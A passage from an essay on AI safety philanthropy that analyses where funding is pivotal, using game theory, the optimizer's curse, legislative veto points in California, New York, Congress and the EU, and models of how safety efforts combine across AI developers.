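Advocacy has a different weakness, because AI companies can respond by lobbying harder. Dickens thinks most of what they invest in policy already goes to opposing safety regulation. Suppose $1 million spent supporting the federal law raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and each dollar opponents spend in response is half as effective. Its chance would still rise by 1 point if they spent $1 million, but not at all if they spent $2 million.

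The essay on displacement argues that opponents will respond to some extent but may not cancel the effect, because advocates have the truth on their side, people distrust technology companies, and extra lobbying has diminishing returns. It also counts the money companies spend on responding as a benefit, but this is a weak reason by itself, since a few million dollars matter little to a company that spends billions on computing.

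How the opponents would otherwise have spent the money matters more. Suppose they would have used it to attack the state law, and each $1 million would have lowered that law's chance of survival by 0.5 points. If they spend $2 million on stopping the federal law instead, the state law's chance of survival is 1 point higher, which adds 0.45 points to the chance of a good outcome. The advocates' $1 million would then have drawn money away from the attack on the state law, and this would do more good than the 0.09 points they hoped to gain from the federal law.

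Game theorists model such contests as Colonel Blotto games. Two sides secretly divide their resources among several battlefields, and the side that commits more to a battlefield wins it. Suppose advocates and opponents each have $6 million to divide among three committees, and each side wants to win two of them.

| Plan | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | Committee 3 | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | Two committees |
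| Two committees | $3 million | $3 million | $0 | One favourite |
| One favourite | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million | Even split |

Every plan in the table loses to another. Any division of the $6 million loses if the opponents know it in advance, because they can afford to spend more in the two committees that receive the least. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and the best committee for the next dollar depends on what the other side does.

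Extra money can also make no difference until it passes a threshold. If opponents put $3 million into each of three committees, advocates need just over $6 million to win two of them. If the bill must pass all three, opponents who know that advocates have put $2 million into each can stop it by spending $3 million in one.

Real committees don't simply side with whoever spends more, and advocates usually learn something about their opponents' plans, so both dangers are smaller in practice than in the game. Rival AI campaign groups in the 2026 US elections are a better test.

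### Who gets the credit

Suppose a project needs $10 million from each of two funders and fails if either refuses. Each funder's counterfactual effect is then 100% of the project, so the two effects add up to 200%. If instead either funder would have paid for everything alone, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the project happened.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging what each funder adds over the orders in which the funders could have joined. When both are necessary, whoever joins last gets the credit for completing the project. When either is enough, whoever joins first gets it. Each funder is first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so each gets half in both cases.

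The counterfactual effect is the right measure for a single decision. If the project is worth $15 million and the other funder has irrevocably paid $10 million, a second $10 million secures the full $15 million of value, so it is worth paying. If the other funder will certainly cover everything, it's better to spend the money elsewhere.

But if neither has paid yet, and each assumes that the other will, each can justify paying $10 million, and together they spend $20 million on something worth $15 million. The Shapley value gives each of them $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million each would pay, so they should drop the project. Shapley values are therefore useful when funders plan together or agree on how to share costs, but they don't predict what will happen if one funder withdraws.

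Jaan Tallinn's contribution to Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking platform, shows how one funder can make others pivotal. According to Manifund, Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. The launch list had about $14.3 million from others, including $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If the condition was all-or-nothing and nobody else stepped in, Moskovitz's withdrawal would have reduced the others' total to $9.3 million and lost Tallinn's $10 million too, so his $5 million made a difference of $15 million. No other funder on the list gave enough to bring the total below $10 million by withdrawing alone. The platform later expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, so Moskovitz's share may no longer have been decisive.

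Credit is harder to assign when grants come years apart. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents a $143,000 grant from August 2023 as a success. The grant gave the research group Timaeus its initial funding, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The early grant could have been essential to Timaeus but had little effect on the $160 million, because Coefficient describes that money as a bet on a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. To judge the early grant, a donor would need to know whether someone else would have funded Timaeus and what Resolution would have been without Timaeus.

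### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The Timaeus grant is also an example that Manifund picked because it went well. Selection can bias estimates made before the money is spent, too. A funder who estimates the leverage of many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually have overestimated that project's leverage, because the highest estimate tends to contain a large error in the project's favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

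Suppose ten projects are all worth 1 unit per dollar, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the best-looking project will seem worth about 2.5. With a hundred projects, the best-looking one will seem worth about 3.5, though every project is still worth 1.

When the projects' true values differ, the highest estimate is some evidence of a better project. If the true values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors are the same as before, the best-looking of ten projects has an average estimate of about 2.7 and an average true value of about 1.3. Choosing it is better than choosing at random, but most of its apparent advantage is error.

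The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move the noisiest ones furthest:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

For the project estimated at 2.7, the correction keeps only a fifth of the difference from the average. Another project might have an estimate of 1.8 with an error of 0.25. The correction keeps four-fifths of that difference and gives about 1.6, so the second project is the better choice.

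Estimates of how pivotal a point is are among the noisiest a funder will use. Even for a US presidential election, which has known rules and many polls, one forecaster's estimate of the chance that a Pennsylvania vote would be decisive tripled by the last week. Estimates for AI decisions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If ten points have the same leverage and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, the highest estimate will be about five times too high. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the highest estimate will be about 35 times too high.

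The curse also affects a field with many funders. If ten funders assess the same project independently and any one of them can fund it alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it goes ahead. A project that nine funders have rejected may still be worth funding, but the tenth should want to know about those rejections.

In the three-point example, $1 million spent on the state law gained about 2.3 times as much as $1 million spent on the developer. If both estimates of the gain were typically wrong by a factor of three, independently of each other, and the funder had no other evidence, the state law would be the better choice only about 70% of the time.

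## Which lawmakers, executives and jurisdictions decide AI rules

Pivot probabilities are easiest to estimate where written rules determine how people's choices produce a result, which in AI governance mostly means lawmaking. A bill goes through steps in a known order: someone decides whether it gets a vote, legislators vote on it, an executive signs or vetoes it, and a court or a higher level of government may later overrule it. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop the bill.

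In an invented example, the leaders of a state legislature have a 30% chance of putting an AI bill to a vote, and the bill has a 95% chance of passing if they do. The governor then has a 60% chance of signing it, and the law has an 80% chance of surviving the courts and Congress. The bill's overall chance is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, and each step's pivot probability is the product of the other three steps' probabilities.

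| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Pivot probability at the start | Pivot probability once the bill has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders schedule a vote | 0.30 | 0.46 | – |
| Members pass the bill | 0.95 | 0.14 | – |
| Governor signs | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Law survives later challenges | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The governor's decision is the most uncertain step, but at the start the leaders are twice as likely as the governor to decide the result. Once the bill has passed, the probability that the governor decides the result rises to 0.8. The best person to persuade therefore changes as the bill advances, and a donor who arrives after the vote is too late to influence the leaders.

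### The vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto

Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the deciding vote in the US Congress is often the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. A filibuster is a minority's refusal to let debate end, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop one. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

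Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the order of moves in Krehbiel's model. The middle legislator proposes a bill or leaves the law alone, the filibuster pivot decides whether to let it through, the president signs or vetoes, and Congress may override. Now line up the senators by how strict they want AI rules to be, with a president who wants few rules:

strictest rules ← 41st senator (F) – middle senator (M) – 67th senator (V) – president (P) → fewest rules

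If senators are ranked from left to right, the 41st from the left casts the deciding vote on a bill that loosens AI rules, because the bill needs 60 votes and its support starts from the right. This president will veto a bill that tightens the rules, so that bill needs 67 votes, starting from the left.

For example, the line could run from 0 for the strictest rules to 100 for no rules, with F at 40, M at 50, V at 65 and P at 90. Between two laws, everyone prefers the one closer to their own position.

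| Current law | New law | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | Middle senator |
| 75 | 55 | 67th senator |
| 60 | No change | 67th senator |
| 35 | 45 | 41st senator |

If the current law is at 75, the 67th senator, at 65, will accept a new law as strict as 55, because both laws are 10 units from that position. If the current law is at 60, any stricter bill would move the law further from the 67th senator, so the veto stands, and the middle senator doesn't want a looser law. Any law between 40 and 65 is therefore stuck. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval, and it can be wide even when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

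An election can therefore replace the middle senator without changing the law. If M moved from 50 to 54, a law at 75 would still end up at 55. The outcome of an AI bill may depend on a senator whose seat nobody contested, even if control of the Senate is the most uncertain result of the election.

The main weakness of Krehbiel's model, though, is that it leaves out parties. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of old student notes, contrasts it with the cartel theory of Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in which the majority party's leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of their own members dislike it. If that theory is right, the seat that gives a party its majority matters a great deal, because it determines who controls the agenda. The filibuster pivot also explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s. It seems sensible to use both theories for AI bills, since party leaders decide which bills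 get a vote and the 60th or 67th senator decides which of those can become law.

### California's veto and its successor

State legislatures have no 60-vote rule like the Senate's, but governors can veto bills, and the vote counts on three AI safety bills show how strong that power is. The New York tallies come from Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

| Bill | Assembly vote | Two-thirds of Assembly | Senate vote | Two-thirds of Senate | Governor |
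|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 48–16 | 54 | 30–9 | 27 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 59–7 | 54 | 29–8 | 27 | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 119–22 | 100 | 58–1 | 42 | Signed after a rewrite |

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It passed the Assembly with seven votes more than the 41 it needed and the Senate with nine more than the required 21, so no single legislator was pivotal. Governor Gavin Newsom's decision was both pivotal and uncertain. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. The base rate alone would have suggested a signature, since Newsom vetoed 15.7% of the bills that reached him that year, according to CalMatters (2024).

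SB 1047's supporters were six Assembly votes short of an override, but six more votes would probably not have saved the bill. About 90% of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds, including a drug-pricing bill that passed 70–0 and 38–2. The legislature has not overridden a governor since 1979. Scott Wiener, who wrote both the drug-pricing bill and SB 1047, told CalMatters that overrides "just don't happen". The political scientist Dan Schnur says this is because a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members responsible. Another political scientist, Thad Kousser, suspects that legislators are sometimes glad to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. If so, some yes votes overstate the support for a bill that is likely to be vetoed.

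Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He also accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence. These statements were useful evidence of what Newsom, the pivotal actor, would sign. He convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 built on its recommendations. The new law, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes as "pared-back", requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks.

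LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records enough votes in both chambers to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one since 1979, so Newsom's decision was still pivotal. It was less uncertain than his decision on SB 1047 because SB 53's drafters had kept close to what he had asked for, and he signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The important step for SB 53 was therefore the drafting, months before the vote. Dickens took SB 1047's near-win as a sign that a win was not far off, and one did follow, though with a weaker law. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. But he leaves office in January 2027, so advocates will have to learn a new governor's preferences.

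### New York's leaders and the governor's pen

In New York, the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader decide which bills come to a vote. The RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers, came to a vote in June 2025 despite heavy lobbying by technology companies. According to a supporter, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, used up a lot of political capital to get it scheduled. It passed 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, which suggests that passage was never in doubt once the leaders scheduled it. Their decision was therefore pivotal, and someone who only counted likely yes votes among ordinary members would have missed that.

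MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that speculation about a veto continued until Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The bill would have died if she had not signed it by the end of the year. By the time she signed, Hochul had also used a New York practice called chapter amendments, in which the governor agrees on changes to a bill with legislative leaders and its sponsor after it has passed.

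Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite. The two sides reached a stalemate, and City & State New York (2025) reports that the leaders then won some provisions back. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm was dropped. The deadline for reporting safety incidents stayed at 72 hours, although New York Law Journal (2025) reports strong efforts to extend it to as many as 15 days, as in California.

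Part of the governor's power came from custom. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) explains that the legislature can decide when a governor must act on a bill, but its leaders usually wait until the governor's office asks for it. With majorities of more than two-thirds in both chambers, they could have sent Hochul the RAISE Act in June and threatened an override. They chose not to, which gave her six months to bargain.

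So the leaders decided whether New York would have a law, but Hochul largely decided its contents. Anyone looking only at whether the bill passed would have considered December a complete success. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027.

### A 99–1 vote and the fight over pre-emption

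Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and in 2025 it came close to doing so for AI. In May, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted yes, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. With a one-vote margin, each yes vote was pivotal for the bill, although House leaders might have found another vote or dropped the clause.

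The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. No single vote was pivotal in that roll call, because 51 would have been enough. Individual senators could have changed the outcome earlier, when it was still uncertain and opponents needed four Republicans even if all 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate backer, but then withdrew and moved to strike the whole provision. Almost everyone, including Cruz, voted against the moratorium once it was clear that it would lose, so the final margin is poor evidence of how close it came to surviving.

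Its supporters had used a budget bill because such bills can't be filibustered. An ordinary bill needed 60 votes, including at least seven from outside the Republican party. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were looking for support again that November. They considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text left it out. There too, a few negotiators who controlled the agenda mattered more than the vote on the bill.

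President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Department of Justice to challenge them and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. The privacy group EPIC has contested each such federal move since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (*Broadband Breakfast's Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone can't do this, but an agency can displace state law if Congress has given it that authority and a court agrees that it has. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still discourage state legislators even if the lawsuits fail, though it hasn't discouraged them much so far. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite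 the warning, and Illinois has since joined California and New York in having a law on the most advanced models.

Congress had passed none of the year's pre-emption proposals by early December 2026. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House draft with the three-year override. In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a single national standard for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Stan reports that the Senate draft from September would also put a duty of care on AI companies. These proposals offer much more than a bare moratorium, roughly as Krehbiel's model predicts, because a bill that needs votes from both parties has to give both something.

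The model also applies to state laws, because they are part of the current law that a federal bill would replace. In the example above, state laws at 45 or 60 would survive because they lie inside the gridlock interval. If they were as strict as 35, the 41st senator would accept a looser federal law at 45. Moderately strict state laws are therefore the hardest for Congress to remove, and the filibuster, which blocks strict federal laws, also protects them. The model has only one dimension, so it leaves out trades involving unrelated subjects, which could break the deadlock.

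If Democrats take both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect, they will control the agenda from January 2027. A strict AI law will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any law that passes will probably be a compromise that gives Republicans some pre-emption of state law, so the bill's terms may matter more than whether it passes. Advocates would do well to work on how strong the federal standard is and which powers states keep.

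### When one department can act alone

Executive action can skip most of this chain. In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system.

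SB 53 took a year from the veto of its predecessor to the governor's signature, and the RAISE Act took more than six months from passage to signature. The Commerce Department removed two models from the market with one decision and no legislative vote. That decision was uncertain in a different way from a vote, because outsiders could not count supporters and had no published test for when the department would act. The pivotal people were a few officials who held a legal power Congress had already given the executive branch.

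Reversing such a decision through Congress is much harder than blocking a bill. If a president supports an export control, opponents need 67 senators and 290 representatives to pass a law ending it over a veto, while 41 senators can block most new laws. Opponents can also go to court, but that takes longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable. The administration can also lift a restriction as quickly as it imposed it, so safety advocates who want a rule to outlast the current officials need a law, even though a law is harder to get.

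Preparation is more valuable to funders when the executive branch decides than when the Senate votes. Without a vote, funders cannot campaign to win over a 60th senator, but a technical expert who already advises the department may be able to influence the decision when it is made. Such experts are useful only if the department consults them, so their chance of changing the outcome is small on most days but could be large during a crisis.

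### Four countries can block, three cannot

In the European Union, the Commission, its executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers vote, must both approve them. The Council normally approves a Commission proposal by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member countries (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

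EU countries with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Any 13 countries can also block a law, because that leaves only 14 to support it. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the population but still need a fourth country to block a law. Luxembourg could be that country, although its vote could never affect the result under the Council's 1958 rules.

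Something close to this happened with the AI Act. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the large models on which other AI products are built, and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. If a fourth government had held out with them, they could have blocked the law. All 27 governments endorsed a compromise in February 2024, but that unanimous result, like the 99–1 vote in the Senate, doesn't show where the disagreement was.

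Now that the EU AI Act is law, the Commission is the pivotal actor. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €900 million, hundreds of times the top fine under the RAISE Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. It can do so without a new vote by the member governments. Whether the Commission will use its strongest powers is uncertain, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

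### Whose rules reach beyond their borders

A government's rules affect AI elsewhere if that government hosts the developers, has a market they don't want to lose, or controls something they need, such as chips. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, including those based outside the state.

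A large market's rules can spread worldwide when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than only in that market. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer €100 million a year to follow everywhere. Following it only in the EU costs €130 million, of which €70 million goes to keeping a separate EU version. The company will follow the rule everywhere. If a separate version costs only €20 million, the total falls to €80 million and the company will follow the rule only in the EU. If the rule costs more than the company earns in the EU, it may leave. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules through markets the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules about training and testing, since a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Rules about particular uses are easier to confine to one region.

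A government that controls part of the chip supply can influence AI developers that neither operate nor sell in its country. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. South Korean companies make much of the memory. Each of these countries could disrupt the supply, at least for some years. The United States has the widest reach because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology.

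Washington has the best claim to be the most pivotal jurisdiction because it can pre-empt the states, restrict chips, and force a company to withdraw a model. It is also the hardest place to pass a law, and opponents of regulation know how important it is, so they may match any extra spending there. The better opportunities in Washington are probably narrow, such as the text of a pre-emption clause or the advice that reaches the Commerce Department, where a few informed people can still make a difference.

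States are much more responsive. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act contains similar requirements. That is some evidence that state laws shape federal proposals, although federal drafters might have chosen the same elements anyway. State work can also keep some of its value after federal pre-emption. If Congress has a 40% chance of overriding a state law and the federal replacement would do half as much good, the state law keeps 80% of its expected value (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), provided that the replacement's content comes from the state law. If Congress would have written the same replacement anyway, the state law adds only 60%, which is the 80% expected with it minus the 20% (0.4 × 0.5) expected without it.

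The case for focusing on the EU is that the Commission already has the legal power to inspect models, so effort can go into helping it recruit technical staff and choose good tests. But the EU regulates access to its market, so it has much less control over models that a company in San Francisco uses only internally, and some of the most dangerous systems may be among these.

Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, no government can recall every copy, so Chinese decisions about what to release affect every other country. China's choices may also determine how much restraint Washington will accept. China's pivot probability is therefore high, but outside donors have very little influence on its government. Research exchanges and work on verifying an agreement are more realistic than lobbying, but they help only if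 Beijing and Washington both come to want one.

Middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom are easier to influence, and fewer advocates work there. Those in the chip supply chain could be pivotal if they acted against Washington's wishes, but they have usually acted under American pressure, as the Dutch government did when it restricted ASML's sales to China. The others matter mostly through coalitions, or as the fourth vote in a blocking minority. A funder considering one of these countries should first identify the decision its government could change, because low costs and friendly officials don't help without one.

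## Weakest links, strongest links and bottlenecks in AI safety

The safety efforts of AI developers combine in ways that nobody chose, unlike votes in a legislature, which are counted under written rules. Which developer is pivotal depends on the problem. Economists face the same difficulty with public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up, until *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) set out two other rules for how they combine.

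### Total, weakest link and best shot

Under the total rule, a community gets the sum of what its members contribute, as when neighbours bail water out of a flooded street. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution. If each household builds its own stretch of a sea wall, the water comes over the lowest stretch, so any one household can leave the whole community unprotected. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure for the same disease and one success is enough.

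Suppose three AI developers, X, Y and Z, have safety levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a funder can raise one of them by 0.05.

| Rule | Result now | Gain from improving X | Gain from improving Y | Gain from improving Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weakest link | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Best shot | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Larger changes can have different effects. Z is the weakest link only until it reaches 0.7, and after that Y and Z have to improve together to raise the result. Under the best-shot rule, raising Y by 0.2 gains nothing, but raising it by 0.3 gains 0.1. X's safety still matters under the weakest-link rule, even though raising its level gains nothing, because the result would drop to 0.2 if X's level fell to 0.2. Under that rule, a funder seeking improvements should focus on Z, while a regulator worried about backsliding has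 to watch all three.

In practice, a safeguard either holds or fails, so we can also read the three levels as independent probabilities that each safeguard holds. The weakest-link rule then describes a system that works only if every safeguard holds, and the best-shot rule describes one that works if at least one does.

| System | Chance of a good outcome | Pivot probability of X | Of Y | Of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
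| Every barrier must hold | 0.252 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Any one is enough | 0.982 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

X decides the outcome in the top row when Y and Z both hold (0.7 × 0.4), and in the bottom row when both fail (0.3 × 0.6). These probabilities are Birnbaum importances, which engineers use to measure how much a machine's reliability changes with the reliability of each part. The weakest developer is still the most pivotal when every barrier must hold, and the strongest is when any one barrier is enough, but the other developers now matter too.

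A best-shot problem, in which one success is enough, favours spending on the strongest developer only if that developer can still improve about as easily as the others. Suppose $1 million cuts any developer's chance of failing by a tenth. It would raise X's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91 and Z's from 0.40 to 0.46. If every barrier must hold, the money adds 0.28 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome when spent at X and 3.78 points at Z. If one barrier is enough, it adds 0.18 points at X, Y or Z, because the chance that all three fail drops by a tenth in each case.

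People also behave differently under the three rules. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Anyone who cuts back on the sea wall floods their own house too, but a team that stops looking for the cure may still benefit if another team finds it. AI companies therefore have a reason to rely on each other for safety research that anyone can copy, which makes such research a natural choice for donors. The low free riding under the weakest-link rule is less reassuring for AI, because a company that releases a badly guarded model suffers only a small part of the harm.

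### Misuse, discovery and loss of control

Misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack will look for the least guarded model that is capable enough to help. If all three developers' models are capable enough, the protection is 0.4, however careful X is. If Z's model is too weak to help, Z's safeguards don't matter and the protection is 0.7. A developer with poor safeguards can therefore do no harm for years, then become pivotal when its models improve. The total rule fits better for everyday crime such as fraud, where damage grows with the number of people who have a suitable tool.

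Finding an alignment method that others can copy is a best-shot problem. If three research teams each have an independent 40% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78.4%. But teams in the same field often share ideas, and if all three pursue the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is 40%. A fourth team with a separate idea and the same odds would add about 9 percentage points if the first three are independent and 24 if they share an idea, so a funder should care a lot about whether a new team is trying something different.

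Developers also have to adopt the method, which is a weakest-link problem again. Suppose X, Y and Z would adopt it with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and the outcome is good only if all three do. With three independent research teams, the chance that at least one finds the method and all three developers adopt it is 0.784 × 0.4275, or about 34%. Z's decision to adopt has a pivot probability of 0.67, compared with 0.15 for each research team's success. Making the method cheap enough for a reluctant company may therefore be worth more than another attempt at discovery.

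Loss of control fits neither rule well. The developer with the most capable systems will probably be the first that could lose control of something dangerous, so the outcome at that point depends on that developer's own safety level, whether that is 0.9 or 0.4. The most capable developer need not be the most careful. What happens next is harder to judge, because the other developers reach the same capability later and each could fail in turn.

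### The leader or the followers?

Suppose X is the leader and gets through safely. Let d be the chance that this protects the world from later failures, for example because X's system finds and repairs security holes, or because governments use the time to hold the others back. If it doesn't, Y and Z must succeed too. Then:

chance of a good outcome = 0.9 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.7 × 0.4)

| d | Chance of a good outcome | Pivot probability of X | Pivot probability of Z |
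|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

With these invented levels, the leader is more pivotal than the weakest follower when d is above about 26%. Much of the disagreement about whom to work on is about the value of d, although people rarely describe it that way.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a different argument for working on the leader. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and says this works far better from the frontier. If that's right, some of the effort spent on X also improves Z. Even with d at zero, improving X would do more good than improving Z if Z copied at least 0.56 points of every point X gained. The Future of Life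 Institute's summer grades are discouraging, since three developers still failed while Anthropic came top. Amodei can fairly answer that the failing companies might have been worse without an example, and that Anthropic's support helped pass SB 53, which also binds its rivals.

The case for working on the followers is partly that they limit what the leader can do. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If a follower slows down, or governments slow it down, the leader has room to be careful. On this account, a dollar spent on a follower can improve the leader, the reverse of Amodei's argument that a dollar spent on the leader can improve the followers.

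How long followers take to catch up matters for both arguments. Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score. Several flagship open models were two to six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares them by their hacking skills.

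| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 64 days |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Trend across open models | about 4.4 months |
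| Cyber capability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Any single figure for the lag depends a good deal on the date. Kimi's lag grew by a day every day after its release, and the lag will drop when somebody releases a better open model. Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months, but such trends rest on few models, so I wouldn't plan around that date.

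For misuse, the lag that matters is how long open models take to match closed ones on the dangerous skill. Barry's figure implies that when a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders have roughly half a year before an open model has it too. If closed developers guard that ability well and defenders can fix the exposed systems in four months, the safeguards have held attackers off for long enough. If the repairs take nine months, attackers have two or three months with a capable open model. Better safeguards on closed models can't help with that, but faster repairs or a later open release could.

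The table is a poor guide to loss of control. The leader's closest rivals are other companies with closed models, so the leader probably cannot pause for three months without being overtaken. However, Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, the most capable systems may spend some months inside one company, where nobody else's safeguards apply.

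Together, these points support working on followers to prevent misuse and on the leader to prevent an early loss of control. The exception is a follower that outsiders can hardly influence, such as the Chinese developer of the best open model. Z's high pivot probability may then matter less to donors than a lower one at a company they can influence.

### The critical path

Inside a single developer, one unsolved problem can also delay work on others. Project managers look for the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, because it sets the finish date. A bottleneck is a task on that path. Other tasks have slack, meaning they can run late by some amount without delaying the finish.

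Suppose a developer can't safely release a model until it has been tested for deceptive behaviour and a research team has built a tool to read its internal states. The developer's staff need six months to design the test, and an outside evaluator then needs three months to run it. Meanwhile, the research team works on the tool, which could take anywhere from two to eight months. The tool is the only task whose length is uncertain, but it can't delay the release, because designing and running the test takes nine months. Finishing the tool early would therefore not bring the release forward, whereas the first month saved on the evaluation would certainly bring it forward by a month.

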